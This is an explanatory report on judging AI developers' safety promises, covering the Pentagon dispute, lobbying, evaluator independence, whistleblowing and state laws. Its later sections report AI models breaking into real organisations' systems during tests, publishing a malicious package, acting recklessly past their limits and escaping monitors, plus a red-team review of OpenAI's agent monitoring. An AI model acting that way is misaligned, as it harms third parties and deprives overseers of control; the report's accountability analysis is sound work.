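The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use". It threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, designate the company a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that the law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved.

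These limits still allowed much military work. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence and partly autonomous weapons, and thought fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical to national defence. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, he offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) to keep supplying the company's models "at nominal cost" during the transition.

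Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That estimate comes from a company in a lawsuit. Other losses are easier to confirm. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Anthropic knew the main threats before it refused, so it accepted a serious risk even if it didn't foresee the full consequences.

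The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. In August, a judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

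Other critics think Anthropic's limits allow too much. On 28 February, two days after the refusal, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 120 children. The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) reports that US forces were using a targeting system that runs Claude, though nobody has established whether Claude was involved in this strike. Amodei said in June that Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used its models, but that he thought it had obeyed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web points out that he couldn't know whether the military had obeyed that principle without knowing how it had used the models. In February, an anonymous source had told Fox News that Anthropic could see classified use and was confident that all of it complied with its policy. The two accounts are hard to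 reconcile unless Anthropic could see only some uses.

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers would have worked in parallel, but Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that human approval at that speed could become a "rubber stamp". Anthropic's limit applies only to weapons that work without a person, so a system in which someone glances at each target before approving it would still comply. The company may have kept its promise exactly while allowing uses that many people assumed it ruled out.

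Of the three companies, Anthropic provides the best evidence that a promise constrained a decision, because it accepted a large risk to keep limits that its customer wanted it to drop. It may also have expected to improve its reputation with customers and recruits, or thought that the Pentagon would back down. Its refusal probably didn't deprive the Pentagon of AI for long, since OpenAI announced its own classified deal on 28 February. After criticism, OpenAI added a term barring the military from "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

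### Lobbying compared with public statements

A company's position on legislation is another test, because a law can make a voluntary promise binding. The Future of Life Institute lists what each developer did about specific bills up to June 2026. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. SB 53, which California passed the next year, focuses on transparency. Illinois's SB 315 is a frontier safety bill.

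| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | Opposed by an industry group that represents it | Opposed by a trade group it belongs to |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Opposed by a trade group it belongs to |
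| xAI | Supported by its chief executive, Elon Musk | No public stance | No public stance |

In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that outsiders would help test its models. A year later it opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI objected to state law and not to the tests. It has said that it prefers national rules to separate rules in each state. Outsiders could check this by looking for a federal bill with similar requirements and seeing whether OpenAI supported it. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill in 2026 suggests that its position has changed.

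Political spending is harder to attribute to a company. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, helped set up Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes what it calls "burdensome regulation", including compulsory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund such groups. Brockman's activity is evidence about a senior leader's views, but it isn't the company's official position. Similarly, Google doesn't necessarily agree with everything its trade groups do, so outsiders can check whether it has publicly disagreed with them.

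The Future of Life Institute concludes that the safety rhetoric of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI goes further than their conduct and their positions on legislation. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the contrast is clear in some cases. Hassabis has said he would support a pause in AI development under suitable conditions, which requires nothing of Google until those conditions arise. Meanwhile, Google's trade group opposed a bill that Illinois could actually pass.

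Anthropic's lobbying matches its statements better, and it gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. According to the NYU Stern Center, the venture capital firm 1789 Capital declined to join Anthropic's $30 billion funding round because of the company's support for regulation, though the round still raised the money. Sceptics such as Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argue that some large companies exaggerate extreme risks to win rules that shut out smaller competitors. A company gives up little by supporting a law when it already does what the law requires, so a better test is whether it supports a bill that would make it change its own practice.

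### Sustainability projects compared with emissions

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab tracks deforestation and monitors wildlife, but the data centres that run AI use a great deal of electricity. In 2020, Microsoft promised to be carbon negative by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon from the air than it emits. Its 2025 sustainability report, which covers the year to June 2024, puts total emissions 23.4% above their 2020 level. Over the same period, energy use rose by 168% and revenue by 71%.

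Microsoft's emissions per unit of energy fell by more than half (1.234 ÷ 2.68 is about 0.46), which suggests that its purchases of clean power and other measures had a real effect. But its total emissions, which determine the effect on the climate, rose. Microsoft chose to expand its data centres quickly even though this made the 2030 promise harder to keep.

Reported emissions also depend on the accounting method. Under the market-based method, a company can count electricity as clean if it buys certificates from a wind or solar farm elsewhere. The location-based method uses the actual mix of power on the local grid. Microsoft's electricity emissions in the same year were less than 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide under the first method and about 10 million under the second. Both methods are legitimate, but only the second reflects the strain on the grids where the data centres are.

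In its 2025 environmental report, Google put its own 2024 emissions at 11.5 million tonnes, 51% above 2019, although it aims to halve them by 2030. It also estimated that five of its products, including Nest thermostats and fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, helped other people avoid 26 million tonnes. Readers can't simply subtract these savings from Google's emissions, because the emissions come from a standard inventory, while the savings depend on what people would have done without the products. A household with a Nest thermostat might otherwise have bought a competitor's and saved much the same energy.

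Google cut emissions from its data centres' energy by 12% that year even though their electricity use rose by 27%. This is better evidence of effort than the estimate for its products. Companies have built many more data centres since 2024, so anyone repeating these comparisons should use the newest annual report and keep the same method and base year throughout.

### How far a few cases can go

Outsiders hear mainly about the costly cases that attract publicity. Reporters follow military contracts closely, but few would notice if a company turned down an insurer that wanted to use AI unfairly. Microsoft says it refused some of the Israeli government's requests for emergency help in the weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023, but outsiders know this only because later press reports led the company to publish a statement. Breaches stay hidden too, and the surveillance recordings might never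 have come to light if *The Guardian*'s sources had kept quiet. Outsiders therefore can't use the well-known cases to work out how often a company keeps its promises.

A company that keeps one promise may not keep another. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use in the same month that it weakened its pause commitment. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told The National (2026) that companies "all have their own voluntary red lines and they keep breaking them". Anthropic's refusal contradicts the broadest reading of that claim, but one refusal doesn't show that the company will keep its other promises.

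It helps to start with a promise, rather than a scandal, and look for every decision that tested it. For Google's weapons pledge, that would mean listing all the company's defence contracts from 2018 to 2025, including the routine ones. Outsiders can sometimes obtain contracts. The Intercept sued for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and Biddle (2026) used them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* to describe close working relationships.

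When a decision has two plausible explanations, an assessor can write down what each one predicts and compare the predictions with the company's next decision. If Anthropic refused the Pentagon on principle, it should insist on the same two limits in any future contract, even after the publicity has faded. If it mainly wanted the reputation, it is more likely to accept looser wording that few people will read.

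## Finding evidence the company does not control

Anyone who relied on Microsoft's first review of the Israeli military's use of its products would have drawn the wrong conclusion. An assessor needs evidence from people the company can't direct, pay or edit, or at least needs to know how much influence the company has over them. The table lists sources in order, from those a company usually controls most to those it controls least.

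| Source | What the company usually controls | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports, such as system cards | The tests, the wording and what to leave out | Readers can't see the omissions |
| Tests by evaluators it pays | The contract, the access and often the final text | The evaluator may want another contract |
| Audits against a standard | The scope and the choice of auditor | The auditor may check procedures and not results |
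| Government testing | Access, where testing is voluntary | Full findings often stay confidential |
| Staff accounts | Jobs and confidentiality agreements | One person's view, often hard to confirm |
| Incidents that outsiders discover | Little, though it may hold the records | They reveal failures but not how common they are |

Independent evidence isn't always accurate. A company's engineers usually know its models better than anyone else, and a former employee with no reason to protect the company can still be wrong.

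Two sources that agree are stronger evidence if they are based on separate evidence. When Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, news outlets covered the story immediately. But Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) drew on Anthropic's blog post, so it doesn't independently confirm what the post said.

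### Who pays the evaluator

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers about the outside organisations that test their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai responded. All except Z.ai said they had commissioned outside tests of their most capable public model before releasing it.

OpenAI gave the fullest answer about its ties to evaluators. It reported no financial ties to METR or to the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes. It did not say the same of three other testers, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, but said it had no governance ties to them. OpenAI gives evaluators free credits to run its models, which it doesn't regard as a financial incentive because evaluators use them mainly for the tests. Google DeepMind said it pays evaluators, checks their independence first, and never makes payment depend on their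 conclusions. The published responses include no answer to this question from Anthropic or Meta.

Google DeepMind's rule removes the crudest kind of pressure, but an evaluator may still soften its criticism, hoping to be hired again. The market is also small. Apollo Research has tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Irregular has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An evaluator that upset one of these companies could lose much of its income, and might worry about how the others would react.

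Meta's list of testers included Scale AI, which checked whether Meta's model resisted harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute had asked specifically about organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company, but Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. Scale AI may have done the tests well, but an assessor shouldn't count them as independent. For any paid evaluator, it helps to ask what share of its income comes from the company and whether it has ever published something a client disliked.

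Government institutes don't depend on the companies for money, but they do for access wherever testing is voluntary. OpenAI said some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. The institutes can still publish unwelcome results. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

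### How much access, and for how long

Testing a model with its safety filters on shows whether the filters work, but evaluators need a version without them to learn what the model could do if someone got past them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had provided a version with no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests. It also let evaluators who needed it read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each evaluator's subject.

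Only two companies reported the longest continuous access they gave any evaluator, and both chose "more than two weeks" when the next option was more than three. That is long enough to run prepared tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

An assessor should also check that the evaluator tested the version the company released. Google DeepMind acknowledged making "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, but the model card's summary didn't mention them. Such changes are probably harmless, but outsiders can't tell without knowing what they were.

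If the company keeps a record of the evaluator's questions, it could use them to train its next model to pass. Google DeepMind said it doesn't log evaluators' tests, while OpenAI offers not to retain them on request, where technically possible.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late for some of the worst risks. A company's own staff may have been using the model for months by then, and the model could already have interfered with the company's systems or with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors a model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside the companies, but the survey gives the argument some support. Of the two companies that said when outside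 testing took place, one finished it only after making the model widely available to its own teams.

### Whether the evaluator can publish or delay a release

OpenAI lets evaluators freely publish results from testing the public version of a model. They need its approval to publish results from before the release, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of evaluators' findings and also has the final say over what it publishes.

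Companies have good reasons to redact some details, such as instructions for making a weapon. An evaluator can help readers judge a redacted report by saying publicly whether the missing material matters. Near the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A reader who trusts METR can then trust the conclusions without seeing the redacted material. This works only if the company cannot redact the statement itself.

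The Future of Life Institute didn't ask whether an evaluator's findings could delay a release. Outsiders can get some idea from the dates. If an evaluator delivered its results the day before a launch, the company probably didn't intend to change its plans. Better evidence would be a company changing the model or moving the launch date after an outside test, particularly if the evaluator confirmed it.

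### METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI runs a system that monitors its staff's AI agents for signs of misbehaviour. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe an unusually deep outside test of it. One employee each from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on the test, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They could read OpenAI's internal code, its documents and the monitoring system's instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

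The two reviewers found several gaps and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. METR published an account in October. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated this claim. OpenAI also said in October that it now monitors all evaluations and reinforcement learning training runs of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

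An outsider with ordinary access to ChatGPT could not have found these gaps, because they were in a system that customers never see. Still, the review covers only one system as it stood on 21 July, and it excludes improvements OpenAI was already making. The easiest way to learn whether the repairs worked would be to invite the same two people back.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company.

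Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail, so outsiders can assess the arrangement themselves.

| Question | Transluce's arrangement |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace, but pays Transluce nothing |
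| How much access? | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Who decides on more access? | OpenAI, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| How long? | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended in 2027 |
| Can it publish freely? | It controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models must stay private |
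| Can it delay a release? | It has no stated power to do so |

Transluce, an outside evaluator, will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and the public will learn nothing directly about the internal models, where Apollo Research thinks some of the worst risks arise.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.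 That would probably deter an employee who wanted to report something awkward.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks the four organisations are credible, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. He adds that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different commitment under a White House accord and didn't mention the September pledge. An assessor should judge each promise separately, since OpenAI may have kept the weaker one.

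Apollo Research has a longer arrangement, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and this might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. If the final report finds no problem, readers will need to know whether the evaluators could have found one.

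According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that someone could exploit. It works best with a fixed deadline, such as the 90 days that many security researchers give software companies, because otherwise a slow repair can postpone publication indefinitely.

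### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Some companies point to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard published in December 2023. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have one for some of their products or services.

The standard requires an organisation to run a management system for AI. The organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body examines documents and interviews staff to check that the organisation does these things. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller check each year.

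The certificate covers this process, not the safety of any model. Suppose a company assesses its hiring tool, finds that it rejects older applicants too often, and decides that the risk is acceptable. An auditor would check that the company carried out the assessment properly and that the right person approved the decision. The company could pass while the tool kept rejecting older applicants too often. The standard also doesn't set a level of danger at which a company must hold back a model.

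A certificate is still useful evidence against policy–practice decoupling, because an outsider has looked for signs that staff follow the policy. Its value depends on the scope, which the company chooses. A certificate for a company's cloud services might not cover the chatbot it sells to consumers. An assessor should read the scope statement, check that a recognised body accredited the certifier, and ask for the "statement of applicability", in which the company lists the controls it has adopted from the standard and justifies any omissions.

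### Proposals for frontier audits

A frontier audit would go further and check a developer's safety claims against private evidence. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which published the most detailed proposal in January 2026. The proposal describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine a system for a limited time with limited access. At the highest, they verify the company's conduct continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Readers could use an audit's level to judge roughly how much confidence to place in it.

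So far, developers have mostly run pilots on terms they negotiate one at a time, but evaluators have begun to write common rules. Transluce, for example, will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. There is still no agreed test of what counts as safe enough, and a company that dislikes an auditor can usually choose another or none.

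Supporters often compare these audits with financial audits, which show that an audit needn't be worthless just because the company pays for it. But financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules, and courts and regulators can punish them for negligence. Without similar rules and penalties, AI audits could become the ritual inspections that Meyer and Rowan described. A common fund, like the one the Brennan Center suggested for election pledges, would at least stop companies from paying their auditors directly.

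### What a whistleblowing policy should contain

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor does. A sound whistleblowing policy covers serious safety concerns as well as broken laws, and protects contractors and former staff. It lets people report anonymously to someone outside the chain of command, sets deadlines for a response, and specifies what people who report may do if the company doesn't act. It also provides remedies for retaliation, such as getting their job back.

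The companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute allow a partial comparison of their policies for reporting misconduct. OpenAI publishes its policy. Anthropic publishes one for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in February 2026 it updated the reporting policy to let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. It describes its broader policy, for other kinds of misconduct, as internal. Meta keeps its full policy private but publishes a summary in its code of conduct. Google DeepMind and Z.ai reported no changes since the previous year and skipped the detailed questions.

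OpenAI's list of protected people left out former employees, and its list of concerns left out misleading statements to outsiders about what its AI can do. The other two companies that answered included both. OpenAI claimed full protection for a category of outside disclosures that included those to journalists and civil-society groups, but its explanatory note mentions only disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. OpenAI also said that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures, though not reports to regulators. An employee would have to read the policy itself, and probably consult a lawyer, before relying on the broader claim.

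Meta is developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. Employees will be able to report anonymously, but every report will eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, among others. This could deter someone whose complaint is about one of them. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company.

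All three companies said their investigators could hire outside experts without approval. Yet on a separate question about technical expertise, none selected the option of having a budget to do so without management's permission. Only one company gave a timetable, promising to acknowledge a report within seven days and provide an update within 30. None committed to compensating or reinstating people who suffered retaliation.

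These answers describe what the policies allow, and the law gives some employees further protection. To learn whether a policy works, an assessor would need to know how many reports staff made, how many led to changes, and how many of the staff who made reports still worked at the company a year later.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

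The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was Korbak's way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a real rule while doing useful safety work. To judge them, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, what their managers had authorised, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if colleagues had routinely sent METR the same kind of material without punishment, and much stronger if the researchers had ignored a clear warning.

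The dismissals could affect outside evaluation whichever side is right. METR learned about OpenAI's monitoring partly by interviewing its engineers. Employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs will probably say less in such interviews, unless OpenAI tells them clearly what they may discuss.

### What resignations can prove

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company, whose culture he called "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

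A resignation shows that someone who knew the company well was worried enough to quit, but it doesn't show that they knew something alarming that outsiders don't. After Coxon left, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Hubinger considered current models low-risk. So two people at the same company can both take the danger seriously and disagree about whether to work there.

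Robinson's job makes that criticism especially relevant to anyone who relies on OpenAI's system cards. Outsiders can't check a judgement like "broken", but they could check a claim that a particular report left out a particular test, or that a manager changed a conclusion. When a former employee speaks publicly, an assessor should pick out such claims and look for a document or a second witness.

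Counting public resignations isn't very informative. At a hypothetical company where 500 of 5,000 employees leave each year, two or three public protests would be weak evidence of what most staff think. Silence is also hard to interpret, because some people keep quiet because they are satisfied and others because of confidentiality agreements or valuable shares. In October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers. If many do, those companies may have fewer public resignations later because their critics have already left.

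### Anthropic's incident disclosures

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

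| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems, and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents occurs |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its own records and stops its hacking tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner and the three organisations |
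| 30 July | It publishes its account |
| August | It finds the January incident |
| September | It discloses the January incident and revises its explanation |

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents six days after identifying them, but it had taken about three months to notice the earliest of these and about seven months to notice the one from January. It began looking only because of OpenAI's announcement. The two organisations it was able to reach before publishing had not detected the break-ins, so the incidents might never have become public if Anthropic had kept quiet. This is good evidence that the company was honest once it knew about the incidents and that its monitoring before then was weak.

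An outside evaluator, METR, helped to uncover the fourth incident before its own investigation had started. Anthropic found the incident while gathering transcripts for METR, among records that its first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious. An assessor should treat that result with some caution, because Claude might make the same mistake as one of Anthropic's new monitors. Anthropic found that this monitor would have missed the malicious package because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

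Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had acted on a false belief about where they were. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task. When researchers replayed the malicious-package case with stronger hints that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The first explanation made its models look better, so Anthropic's willingness to correct it counts in the company's favour. The change is also a reason to treat any company's first account of an incident as provisional.

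Anthropic describes several changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action takes effect. Outside testers who use models with weaker safeguards must now keep tests off the internet by default, check this before each evaluation, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and monitor it as it works.

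The same outside partner, Irregular, had built all four faulty tests. Anthropic accepted that both companies could have caught the mistake by checking the connections and watching the tests more closely. So an independent evaluator is not necessarily competent, and an assessor should ask how the evaluator secures its tests.

Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for eight weeks, with a possible extension. METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. The agreed terms are broader than the access critics described at OpenAI, and METR's account of what it received will be the best test of whether the access was broader in practice.

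Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would penalise those that search most thoroughly. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none, even if its models behave better. When a company reports no incidents, it is useful to ask how many records it searched, how it searched them, and whether anyone outside the company checked.

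## Checking which commitments the law enforces

Someone who catches a company breaking a voluntary commitment can publicise it but usually can't force the company to act, though regulators and courts sometimes can. California requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them for not following their own frameworks. The EU AI Act imposes duties that apply regardless of what a company has promised. Older laws against deceiving customers also cover claims about AI safety. Two state attorneys general attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. For any promise, an assessor needs to know whether any of these laws or conditions applies, who can enforce it and what they would have to prove.

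### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model but little revenue would still have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a framework, and the clause that sets the fines mentions only large developers.

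Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of using models internally. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or require a company ever to pause. The company chooses most of the framework's content, and the state can then hold the company to it.

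California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. SB 53 therefore doesn't cover a promise to test hiring tools for bias. It probably doesn't cover Anthropic's limits on military use either, because the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

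Large developers have to publish three things that help an assessor:

- any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days
- a report on each new frontier model, no later than its release, summarising the risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part
- a description of any redactions and the reasons for them, as far as security allows

Companies also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this among the late changes to the bill. The confidentiality leaves the public without the documents most relevant to the break-ins of 2026, which happened while companies were testing models internally.

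Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers only cases where someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so under the 2025 wording OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in.

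That August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law, but the Future of Life Institute recorded no public stance from OpenAI on the bill.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with it. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The protection doesn't cover reports to journalists or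 outside evaluators such as METR, and the legislature removed contractors from it before passing the bill.

Fines depend on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's current rate, $1 million is about ten minutes of revenue. Bad publicity and the prospect of handing over internal documents in court probably deter such a company more than the fine does.

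One office does all the enforcing, so its expertise matters. Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme in February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but neither was in force in early December 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
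|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

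New York's law also requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The governor, Kathy Hochul, thought the original bill wasn't specific enough and agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the cap on fines. The biggest difference from California's law may be the regulator's power to make rules, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Department of Financial Services could use this power to make vague duties more specific without a new law.

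Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass. But an auditor with inside access is much more likely than an attorney general to notice that a company skipped a test. The law firm Latham & Watkins sets out the Illinois penalties, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the staggered dates. An Illinois company that has no framework in 2027 is not breaking the law by lacking one.

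Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer the same models in every state. Congress could change this, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a broad AI bill was before Congress in November 2026 with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic.

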